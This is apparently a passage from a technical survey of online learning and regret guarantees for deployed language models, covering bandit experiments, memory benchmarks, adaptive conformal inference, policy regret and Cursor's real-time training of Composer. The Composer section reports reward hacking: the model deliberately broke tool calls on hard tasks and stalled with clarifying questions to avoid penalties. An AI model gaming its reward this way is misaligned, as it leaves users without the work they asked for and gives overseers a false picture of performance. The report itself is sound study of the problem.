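Training can make up for some of the lost memory by giving the model good prior weights. If a mixture starts every session with a weight of 0.9 on the source that fits, its log-loss regret against that source is at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 per session and 105,000 over a million sessions. If the world changes and the source that fits now has a prior weight of 0.001, the bound rises to about 6.9 per session. A model with frozen weights starts every session from the same outdated prior, so its bound over a million sessions is 6.9 million. A mixture that carried its source weights over from session to session would have a total bound of 6.9 against that source.

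Sessions also can't grow indefinitely, because the context has a maximum length and takes more computation to process as it gets longer. If a model reprocesses the whole history in every round, the total work grows with the square of the number of rounds. A compact state, such as the vector of experts' weights, avoids this.

### Earlier regret experiments on language models

A regret bound covers every possible sequence of losses, while an experiment can only measure regret on the sequences the researchers chose. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments with GPT-4 and several other models. In each round, the prompt contained the past losses of every option, and the model had to divide its probability among the options. The prompt contained no instruction to minimise regret and no explanation of how to use the history.

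The researchers used two tests of whether regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. They checked whether average regret fell in most rounds, and they fitted a curve in which regret after t rounds is proportional to t^β, where β below 1 suggests sublinear growth. The models passed on most sequences, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard algorithms. In runs of 500 rounds with uniformly random losses, β was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for a version of Hedge. If these trends continued, a run ten times as long would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 7 and Hedge's by about 4.

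The researchers also found sequences on which they could not rule out linear regret. In one, the better of two options alternated from round to round, with some noise in the losses. In another, an adversary gave a loss of 10 to whichever option the model favoured and 0 to the other. A model that puts all its probability on one option in each round would lose 1,000 over 100 such rounds, while the better option would lose at most 500, so the model's regret would be at least 500. Hedge's regret would be at most about 59. GPT-4 handled the exact alternating pattern that defeats follow-the-leader, apparently by recognising it. Recognising patterns helps on regular sequences but does not protect against an adversary who reacts to the model's choices.

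Models had more trouble with bandit feedback. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had models choose among five buttons. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button again after the early rounds. Each round without the best button lowers the expected reward by 0.2, so regret in these runs is close to 100 after 500 rounds and still growing.

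The only combination of model and prompt that worked well was GPT-4 with a prompt that suggested exploring, asked for step-by-step reasoning and included each button's average payout, which an outside program had calculated. With this prompt, GPT-4 explored about as effectively as Thompson sampling. Without the averages, the same prompt failed. By calculating them, the program did the part of the learning that Hedge does with its running totals.

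### Newer models and the effect of names

More recent models can match a standard algorithm on a simple bandit problem but fail when only the names of the options change. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options with different rewards. They named the options with random strings in some runs and "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" in others. These descriptive names either matched the rewards or were swapped between the best and worst options.

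The results below are for a task about recommending clothes, without noise in the rewards. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best option, and 1 means always choosing the worst:

| Learner | Random names | Matching names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

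With random names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB1, which ignores names. With swapped names, Qwen's regret was close to the maximum, so testing only random names could wrongly suggest that it has something like UCB1's guarantee. Gemini was more robust to swapped names, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the same task when general knowledge about the names pointed to the wrong answer.

The mixture bound does not exclude such failures. A model that always picks the option called "Highest" and receives a reward of 25 each time can learn to predict that reward perfectly. Its log loss is then low, but it never tries another option that gives a reward of 75. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when all the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same. UCB1 would explore the same amount in both cases.

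### Written notes as the learner's state

Anand and colleagues also tested whether a language model learns better if it writes down what it has learned. In each of 100 rounds, DeepSeek-V3 saw yes-or-no predictions from four experts, made its own, and then received the correct answer. The whole history stayed in its context. In half of the conditions, it also wrote a short note after each round, which it received again in the next. The experts were either abstract or weather forecasters, and the model answered without a reasoning mode. Average regret over 30 sequences was:

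| Experts | Task | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly the best | Weather | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| One clearly the best | Abstract | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| All of similar quality | Weather | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| All of similar quality | Abstract | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| One almost always wrong | Weather | 21.9 | 12.5 |
| One almost always wrong | Abstract | 17.5 | 5.0 |

Hedge's regret bound for four experts and 100 rounds is 8.3. Without notes, DeepSeek-V3's regret was well above this in four of the six conditions, which is good evidence that it doesn't have Hedge's guarantee. The notes brought its regret below 8.3 in four conditions, but this does not show that it has the guarantee with notes, because its regret may still exceed the bound on a harder sequence.

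In its notes, the model often recorded how many times each expert had been right, such as 94 out of 100 for the best one. Nobody had told it to keep these counts, which Weighted Majority also needs. The counts remained useful when the researchers removed the rest of the history, leaving the note as the model's only record of earlier rounds.

The smaller Qwen-3-14B did not discover this method. Its notes recorded only which experts had been right in the latest round. In the weather task with one clearly best expert, its regret was 32.0 when it had only these notes, compared with 13.1 when it had the full history and no notes. Online learning therefore requires a model to update its stored information well, in addition to having a place to store it.

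### Training language models to learn from repeated attempts

Developers can train for this ability. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did so with a method called ORBIT in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. The model gets three attempts at the same game, with all earlier attempts in its context, and its reward is the number of attempts that succeed. Using the first attempt to gather information can therefore increase its total reward. The researchers define in-context regret as an optimal policy's expected total reward over all attempts, minus the model's.

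They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then froze the weights and tested the models on two games that were not in the training set: finding a way through a maze, and Mastermind, in which the player has to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. The success rates of the 8-billion-parameter model on the third attempt were:

| Game | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ORBIT |
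|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training games, with each attempt rewarded separately, helped in the maze but made later attempts at Mastermind slightly worse. The ORBIT model improved from attempt to attempt in both games. After failing its first attempt at the maze, it visited an average of 4.7 new positions in the second, compared with 1.6 for the original model. A 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 across the two games.

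These results show that the ability to learn in context can transfer to games the model never trained on. They don't show how regret grows over a long session, because the models' limited context length restricted the experiment to three attempts. Lin, Zhu and colleagues also don't prove a regret bound for the trained model. More capable models than GPT-5.2 have since appeared and may avoid many of the failures described above, but low regret on test games would not prove a regret bound for them.

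A developer who needs a guarantee within a session can again make the model one of Hedge's options and keep the running totals in ordinary code. In the test with four experts, the options would be the four experts' predictions and DeepSeek-V3's own. Over 100 rounds, the program would make at most about 9 more mistakes in expectation than the best of the five. The guarantee requires feedback on whether each of the five predictions was right, which is available for yes-or-no questions but usually not in open-ended conversation.

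## Learning across sessions through memory and adaptive components

A program can save Hedge's running totals in a file between sessions. It can also save an AI system's notes, its choice of prompt, or the parameters of a small decision rule that sits on top of the model. All of these can change after every request while the model's weights stay frozen. For some of them, researchers have proved guarantees that hold for as long as the system is in use.

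### Adaptive conformal inference

The simplest adaptive component is a single number, such as the one Gibbs and Candès (2021) use to control prediction sets in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. A prediction set is a range or list of answers that should contain the true answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%.

Ordinary conformal inference builds such sets around any frozen model. Suppose a model forecasts delivery times. The developer records its errors on deliveries that were not in the training data and finds that 90% of the errors are at most 10 minutes. The system then outputs each forecast plus or minus 10 minutes. About 90% of new delivery times will fall within their ranges if the new deliveries come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, but a distribution shift can break this guarantee.

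Adaptive conformal inference changes the width of the range in response to feedback. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1. In round t the system uses an adjustable level αₜ instead of α, and outputs the range that would have covered a share 1 − αₜ of the recorded errors. It then updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the true answer fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. Each miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the range, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the range. One miss cancels nine hits, so αₜ has no net change only if one round in ten is a miss.

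They prove that on any sequence of data, after T rounds,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof has two steps:

1. If αₜ falls below 0, the system outputs a range that contains every possible value. It can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the range is empty, the system misses and αₜ falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up all the updates gives α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of misses). By step 1, the left side is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in size. Dividing by γT gives the bound.

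With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the number of misses is always within 181 of a tenth of the rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%. After 10,000, it must be between 8.2% and 11.8%, and after a million it is almost exactly 10%.

This guarantee covers only how often the range contains the truth, so the model can still be inaccurate. Suppose roadworks make every forecast wrong by more than any of the recorded errors, and the developer doesn't update those records. The system misses 23 times in a row before αₜ drops below zero. It soon settles into a cycle of ten rounds, in which it outputs "any length of time" nine times and a wrong range once. The miss rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but the ranges are useless. In milder cases they only get wider. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes this widening as the most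 obvious consequence of keeping the model fixed while the world changes.

Judged by the bound alone, a large step size would be better. With γ = 1, the number of misses differs from a tenth of the number of rounds by at most 1.9. But a single miss can then push αₜ from 0.1 to −0.8, and the next eight ranges contain every value. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes this trade-off, in which a small step adapts slowly and a large one makes coverage unstable.

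Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices. They refitted the forecasting model every day on the past 1,250 trading days and also updated the recorded errors. With a fixed level of 0.1, coverage still strayed far from 90% on some stocks, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the variation expected by chance. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. Adjusting the level in response to misses therefore kept coverage on target where daily retraining alone did not.

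*CAS* (2026) applied the same theorem to an AI search agent whose policy keeps changing. With any model, the system needs feedback after each round on whether its set contained the true answer.

### OLIVIA's decision layer

A slightly larger component can choose actions. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, add one to a ReAct agent, a language model that alternates between writing down a thought, choosing a tool and reading the tool's output. The language model stays frozen, and the agent chooses its tools as follows:

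1. The model processes the task and the history so far. Its last layer produces a vector u, called the hidden state, which encodes both.
2. For each tool a, OLIVIA stores a vector θ(a) and estimates the tool's reward as the inner product of θ(a) and u.
3. It adds a bonus, which is larger for tools it has rarely tried in similar situations, and picks the tool with the highest total.
4. It receives a reward of 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and updates the statistics of that tool only.

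A frozen language model chooses its next word in a similar way, by multiplying the hidden state by a fixed vector for each word. OLIVIA replaces the fixed vectors for the tools with vectors that it updates. Each starts from the model's representation of the tool's name, so the agent doesn't have to start by choosing at random. OLIVIA calculates the bonus as LinUCB does, the linear bandit algorithm from the previous section, and carries its statistics over from task to task.

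Yu and colleagues compared OLIVIA with a plain ReAct agent and with CLIN, which instead updates a written memory after each task. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of chosen tools that were right with the share of right tools that the agent chose:

| Model | Benchmark | ReAct (frozen) | CLIN (written memory) | OLIVIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ToolBench | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
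| Qwen3-4B | TaskBench | 0.174 | 0.211 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-4B | TaskBench-MM | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 0.272 | 0.307 | 0.366 |
| Mistral-7B | ToolBench | 0.386 | 0.394 | 0.420 |
| Mistral-7B | TaskBench | 0.178 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| Mistral-7B | TaskBench-MM | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.207 |
| Mistral-7B | BFCL | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.352 |

OLIVIA did best in seven of the eight comparisons, though often by a small margin. In one task, a user wanted a short web link for a company event. When this task came third in the stream, the agent picked six unrelated tools, all for films, television, video or music. When it came up again in position 935, the agent found all three correct tools, but only after three wrong choices.

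Yu and colleagues measured OLIVIA's regret on synthetic data in which rewards are linear in the features, but they don't prove a regret bound for it. When rewards are linear, the earlier LinUCB bound applies, which is of order d√T × ln T for d features and T rounds. The hidden state of even a small language model has thousands of features. With 2,500 features, and ignoring constants, the bound is larger than T until T reaches about three billion, so it can't explain an improvement within a thousand tasks.

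The feedback is also better than most deployed agents get. After every step, the benchmark checks the chosen tool against a list of correct ones. When the synthetic tests gave a reward only at the end of each task, the share of optimal choices fell from 98% to 36%.

Even a useful LinUCB bound would not account for how each tool choice changes the agent's history and therefore the situations it faces next. The bound compares each choice with the best tool in the situation the agent has reached, even if a better agent would never have got there.

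### Policy regret

Ordinary regret evaluates the comparator on the history the learner created, even if the environment would have reacted differently to the comparator. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how misleading this comparison can be. Suppose whenever a learner takes a certain action, the environment gives every option a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action then loses 1 every round, but so do all its comparators, so its regret stops growing.

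They therefore define policy regret as

the learner's total loss − the total loss of the best fixed option, if the learner had used it from the start.

The two kinds of regret are equal if the environment doesn't react, but the gap between them can reach its maximum if it does. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this, in which an agent chooses between two prompts in every round. If it starts with prompt 0, it never incurs a loss. If it starts with prompt 1, it incurs a loss of 1 in every later round, whichever prompt it uses. For instance, prompt 1 might lead a coding agent to delete files that all later tasks require.

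An agent that starts with prompt 1 loses T − 1 in total. On the history it created, either fixed prompt would also lose T − 1, so the agent's ordinary regret is zero. But using prompt 0 from the start would have lost nothing, so the agent's policy regret is T − 1.

No algorithm can rule this out. Kim and colleagues prove that if the agent cannot know in advance which prompt does the damage, its expected policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two possible environments. Arora and colleagues had already proved that any learner's policy regret can grow in proportion to T if the environment's memory is unlimited.

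A guarantee is possible if the environment reacts only to the current choice and the last m choices before it. Arora and colleagues' method takes any bandit algorithm and makes it hold each choice for a batch of τ rounds, after which the algorithm learns from the average loss. Only the first m rounds of a batch can still show the effects of the previous choice. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its policy regret is at most

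τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

For EXP3 with the best batch length, this bound grows as T^(2/3). With 10 options, a billion rounds and m = 100, the best length is about 6,300 rounds and the bound about 48 million, or 0.05 a round. When the environment reacts, updating less often makes the guarantee possible, because the learner has to stick with an option for a while to see its lasting effects. When the environment doesn't react, updating less often only weakens the worst-case bound.

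### Three sources of excess loss

Kim and colleagues use policy regret to compare ways of adapting a language model while it is in use. Their system chooses among ready-made configurations, each of which pairs a text, such as a prompt with examples, with either the model's original weights or those weights plus a small trained addition called an adapter. The system can switch configurations every round, but it doesn't create new prompts or adapters. Files and conversation history may persist from round to round.

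The comparator is the best combination of text and weights, used from the start. Kim and colleagues split the system's excess loss over this comparator into three parts:

excess loss = selection regret + restriction + state effect

Suppose a coding agent may change only its prompt, and it fails 130 of 1,000 tasks. Selection regret is calculated by scoring each choice as if the agent had used that prompt from the start and then faced the same task. Suppose the agent's choices would have led to 120 failures under this scoring, while the best single prompt, used throughout, would have led to 110. The selection regret is then 10 failures. If the best combination of prompt and adapter would have failed only 90 tasks, the restriction to prompts accounts for another 20 failures. The difference between the actual 130 failures and the scored 120 is the state effect, which comes from files and history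 left by the agent's earlier choices.

If nothing persists between rounds and the system sees the loss of every configuration, it can use Hedge, which keeps its expected selection regret over N configurations within the usual bound of √(T ln N / 2). This bound doesn't cover the restriction, which can grow in proportion to T however well the system selects.

An experiment on Spider, a benchmark of questions to translate into database queries, shows how much the restriction can matter. Kim and colleagues gave the model Qwen3.5-9B six prompts and four sets of weights, the original and three adapters. Hedge chose among them over 1,034 questions. The questions were independent, so there was no state effect. The results are averages over three rounds of adapter training:

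| Hedge may choose among | Configurations | Selection regret | Restriction | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 6 | 8.9 | 51.3 | 359.9 |
| Prompts and weights | 24 | 15.4 | 0 | 315.0 |

The system that chose only among prompts had the lower selection regret but failed on about 45 more questions. Even its best prompt failed 351 times, compared with about 300 for the best combination. A developer who looked only at regret within each set of options would have preferred the system that failed more often.

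Freezing did better than both. When the researchers picked the best of the 24 configurations on separate development questions and kept it throughout, it failed 309.3 questions on average, about 0.0093 more failures per question than the best configuration in hindsight. By the earlier break-even formula, the per-question Hedge bound would fall below this gap only after about 18,000 questions.

### The cost of lasting effects

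To bound the state effect as well, Kim and colleagues assume bounded influence, meaning that a choice has no effect on losses more than m rounds later. They use a lazy version of Hedge, which usually keeps its current configuration. After a round in which that configuration would have had a loss of d on its own history, the algorithm keeps it with probability exp(−ηd) and otherwise draws a new one with Hedge's probabilities. This gives each configuration the same probability in each round as ordinary Hedge does, but with at most η(T − 1) switches in expectation. With the best learning rate, policy regret is at most

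2√(ln N × (T/8 + m(T − 1))).

If m = 0, this is the ordinary Hedge bound. For 24 configurations and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,260 with m = 0, 7,200 with m = 4 and 35,700 with m = 100.

The algorithm must know what every configuration would have lost if the system had used it from the start. In the example, a developer would have to run 24 copies of the agent side by side, each with its own files and history. Kim and colleagues also give bounds for systems that learn less. With m = 4 and a million rounds, they are:

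| What the system learns after each round | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|
| The loss of all 24 configurations, each on its own history | 7,200 |
| The loss of one configuration, tested separately on its own history | 14,300 |
| Only the loss of the configuration in use | 160,000 |

The separate tests in the middle row must not depend on what happens in deployment. In the last row, the system keeps each configuration for about 75 rounds, much like the batches that Arora and colleagues use.

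Switching less often can help or hurt, depending on how a mixed history affects losses. In a simulation with 4,096 rounds, each loss was 0.2 higher if the recent history mixed different configurations. Ordinary Hedge then lost 590 more than the best fixed configuration, and the lazy version lost 149 more. When a mixed history lowered losses by 0.2 instead, ordinary Hedge did better than the lazy version by about 441. In real dialogues about databases, which were at most five turns long, the effect of the history was tiny, at about 2 failures or fewer in 1,203 turns.

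Bounded influence is a demanding assumption for a system with persistent memory. Developers add memory so that a lesson from the first week still affects answers in the tenth, and a wrong note can last just as long. Clearing old notes doesn't guarantee bounded influence, because a bad first answer may lead a user to stop asking about a topic, and that choice still affects which tasks the system gets. Kim and colleagues do extend their results to effects that never disappear but fade by a constant factor each round.

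### Memory systems in practice

Most memory systems lack a regret analysis, so the evidence about them comes from benchmarks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduces one made up of sequences of related problems in six domains: software engineering, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying databases, poker and sales forecasting. Each sequence contains something to discover that a model can't know from its training, such as the weaknesses of a particular poker opponent.

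In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent formats. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. An agent that remembers what the tables contain needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

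Asawa and colleagues run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated history and once with a fresh start for each problem. The difference in reward is the gain. To compare tasks, they divide it by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (reward with history − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If a system's average reward rises from 0.4 without history to 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalized gain is 25%. The run without history is a frozen policy, so the gain measures how much the system would lose by being frozen.

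They tested several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the whole history in the model's context as long as it fits. The notepad system has the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code, a coding agent, compresses its context automatically as it grows. The paper, from June 2026, includes these results:

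| Memory | Model | Normalized gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Keeping everything in context gave the best result, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that this outperforms dedicated memory systems. It clearly did better than ACE and the notepad, but the evidence that it outperforms Mem0 is weaker. When both used GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a lower reward but as high a gain, and the margins of error are 6 to 9 percentage points.

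These results are no longer recent for this field. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems as the paper, with no results for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may learn better from experience. The leaderboard's figures differed slightly from the paper's. Claude Code and full context with Sonnet 4.6 shared the highest average gain, 0.241, and Mem0 was ahead of full context with GPT-5.4, at 0.224 to 0.189.

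Agents often held on to wrong beliefs they had formed early, even when feedback contradicted them. GPT-5.4 with full context gained almost nothing on the first problem after the environment changed, so its gain came from adapting to each new version. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad carried knowledge across such changes best but adapted less well afterwards. Even the top system gained very little in software engineering, poker and disease forecasting.

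The gain compares a system only with its own frozen version, on sequences of 12 to 120 problems. A system with a large gain could still do far worse than some fixed strategy, and on another sequence it could do far worse than its own frozen version.

### Guarantees and feedback compared

The systems differ in what researchers have proved about them and in the feedback that the proofs require:

| System | Proved guarantee | Comparator | Feedback needed each round |
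|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | Miss rate approaches the target on any data | None, only the target rate | Whether the set contained the true answer |
| OLIVIA | None for the full system | For LinUCB alone, the best tool in each situation reached | Whether the chosen tool was right |
| Hedge over configurations, no lasting effects | Regret of at most √(T ln N / 2) | Best configuration on the list | Loss of every configuration |
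| Lazy Hedge, effects last at most m rounds | Policy regret of the order of √((1 + m) T ln N) | Best configuration, used from the start | Loss of every configuration on its own history |
| Full context, notepad, Mem0, ACE | None | None | Depends on the task |

A developer could also get a limited guarantee for a memory system by using Hedge to choose between the system's answers and those of a copy without memory. Over a million requests, the expected total loss would be at most about 590 more than that of the better version. This would protect against a memory full of outdated notes, but it would take roughly twice the computation. The developer would have to score both answers to every request and let each version keep its own history. The guarantee would also require that the choice of answer doesn't affect later requests, which is plausible for translating separate documents but not for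 an agent that edits a shared codebase.

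## Updating the weights from deployment data

Notes, prompts and decision layers leave the network unchanged. A developer can instead keep training the network on deployment data, which seems the most direct way to restore the conditions of a regret theorem. The system must receive a loss after each round, update soon enough for that loss to improve later decisions, and use a learning rule that provably competes with the comparators. Some companies now roughly meet the first two conditions, but the third remains unproved for large networks.

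### Online gradient descent with convex losses

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, so the closest theorem is the one for online gradient descent. Its small steps go against the gradient g, the direction in which the last loss rises fastest. If the losses are convex, the regret proof for parameters w against a fixed comparator u has three steps:

1. A convex loss never falls below its tangent, so the learner's excess loss in a round is at most g · (w − u).
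2. A step of size η changes the squared distance between w and u by at most −2η g · (w − u) + η²‖g‖². If the learner is losing a lot to u, a small step therefore moves it closer to u.
3. Over T rounds, the changes in distance add up to the difference between the first distance and the last. If no distance exceeds D and no gradient is longer than G, the regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. With the best step size, this equals DG√T.

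When the comparator moves, the bound grows by DP/η, where P is the comparator's path length (*Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses*, 2025).

The theorem gives a useful guarantee for updating a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, and advertising systems have long trained on clicks as they come in. Suppose a website uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the user and the advertisement and converts the sum into a probability. Its log loss is convex in the weights, and the system adjusts them once it sees whether the user clicked. If each list of features has length at most 1, so does each gradient. If the weights also stay in a region of diameter 10, regret after a billion advertisements is at most about 316,000, or 0.0003 per advertisement. This bound holds relative to any fixed weights in that region, including any the company might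 have frozen.

The guarantee covers only predictions about the advertisements the system showed, not the choice of which one to show, which is a bandit problem.

### Recommendations and ride-hailing

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a deployed system should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal and its world is too complex for any policy it can reach to be optimal. They consider it a waste that many systems with reliable feedback, such as click-through rates, still run fixed policies.

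Their examples show that even with a good feedback signal, ordinary regret can be the wrong measure. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of video can change what its users like. Ordinary regret would then compare the system with alternatives on an audience that the system has shaped, so policy regret is more appropriate.

Lyft has the same problem, because each match moves a driver to another part of the city and so changes which matches are possible later. In 2021 the company introduced an algorithm that matches drivers to riders and updates its value estimates from the outcomes in real time. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system let drivers complete millions of additional rides a year and raised annual revenue by more than $30 million. Lyft first tested it in switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in live service. Such a test is fair only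 if each period is long enough for the effects of the previous policy to fade. The batches in Arora and colleagues' bound for policy regret have a similar requirement.

### Cursor's Composer

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates large language models with data from users. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Behdin and colleagues report that each cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles about 30 million requests. The updated model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

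The company now does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current version, and the editor records how users respond to it.
2. From billions of tokens of these interactions, Cursor calculates rewards.
3. It works out how to adjust all the model's weights in the light of the rewards, and updates them.
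4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The whole process takes about five hours. It starts from a model that Cursor trained extensively before release. For a later version, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

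A/B tests of Composer 1.5, which compare versions on live users, showed modest but useful gains: edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains don't measure regret, because an A/B test compares the model with only one alternative. But such a test can be stricter than ordinary regret in one respect. If each user keeps the same version throughout, the results for the alternative include the consequences of its own edits, as policy regret requires.

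Composer receives feedback on most edits within an hour, and Cursor can update it every five hours, a very short interval for a language model. But this is bandit feedback, and it is so noisy that each update needs a large batch. Short cycles help because the training data then come from nearly the same version that Cursor is updating. Data from an older version would show how users responded to choices that the current version may no longer make.

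### Low regret on a faulty reward

A regret theorem applies to whatever loss the system records. During Composer's training, the recorded reward twice came apart from what users wanted.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

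In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

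Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a model always solves 80 and has a 30% chance of solving each of the other 20. A success scores 1, a failure scores -1, and a broken call scores 0. If the model tries every task, it solves 86 on average and scores 72. If it breaks its calls on the 20 hard tasks, it solves 80 and scores 80. The comparator with the highest recorded reward therefore breaks its calls on the hard tasks. A learner with a regret bound against that comparator is guaranteed to approach its score, so a better learning algorithm would make the service worse.

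If the recorded loss differs from the true loss by at most ε in each round, then

true regret ≤ recorded regret + 2εT.

The factor of 2 allows for one error in the learner's favour and another against the comparator. If ε is 0.01, the extra term is 20 million over a billion rounds, while the Hedge bound for 1,000 options is 59,000. Further learning does not reduce the extra term, because the feedback contains no information about it.

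Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users notice that their work isn't done. Each exploit then serves as a bug report, as both failures at Cursor did. This works only for faults that users or engineers can see. Correcting the reward also changes the loss function, so low regret under the old reward is not evidence of low regret under the new one.

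### Why the convex proof fails for large networks

Even with a perfect reward, the first step of the proof for gradient descent fails when the loss isn't convex. Suppose the loss is the same in every round and has two valleys, with a lowest loss of 0.3 in one and 0.1 in the other. If gradient descent starts in the shallower valley and takes small steps, it settles at the bottom of that valley, where the gradient is zero. It then loses 0.2 more than the best comparator in every round, or 200,000 over a million rounds.

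No deterministic algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret on arbitrary non-convex losses. Hedge, which chooses at random among N options, can in principle, because it doesn't need convexity and could treat every possible setting of the weights as an option. For a network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, ln N is about 11 billion. The Hedge bound would then allow the maximum loss in every round until about 5.5 billion rounds had passed, and would fall to an average regret of 0.01 a round only after 55 trillion. The algorithm would also be impossible to run, because it has to keep a total for each of the N networks.

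In recent work, theorists therefore look for special kinds of non-convex loss. A loss is hidden-convex if it becomes convex after a change of variables. For example, (x² − 0.5)² isn't convex for x between 0.1 and 1, but substituting z = x² gives (z − 0.5)², which is convex. Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* that ordinary gradient descent has regret of the order of √T on such losses, even if the learner doesn't know the change of variables. The best earlier bound was of the order of T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the new result lowers the bound for a billion rounds from a million to about 32,000. If the learner observes only one loss value per round, the bound is of the order of T^(3/4), or about 5.6 million for a billion rounds.

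The change of variables must be the same in every round and must satisfy a geometric condition. Barakat and colleagues give an example that violates this condition, in which gradient descent has regret proportional to T. They extend the guarantee beyond convex losses, but showing that a network with billions of weights meets their conditions would be a separate and much harder problem.

Delayed feedback is a less serious problem. If every loss arrives d rounds late, a learner can run d + 1 copies of itself in rotation, so that each copy receives its feedback before its next turn. For gradient descent with convex losses, this multiplies the regret bound by √(d + 1).

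Missing or ambiguous feedback is harder to deal with. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a user's next message may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for any. "Make it shorter" could be a rule for all emails or a remark about this one. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that the developer's servers usually can't access the user's environment, so they can't check whether an answer worked. Its method extracts general lessons from records of use, trains them into the model, and redeploys it to collect more records.

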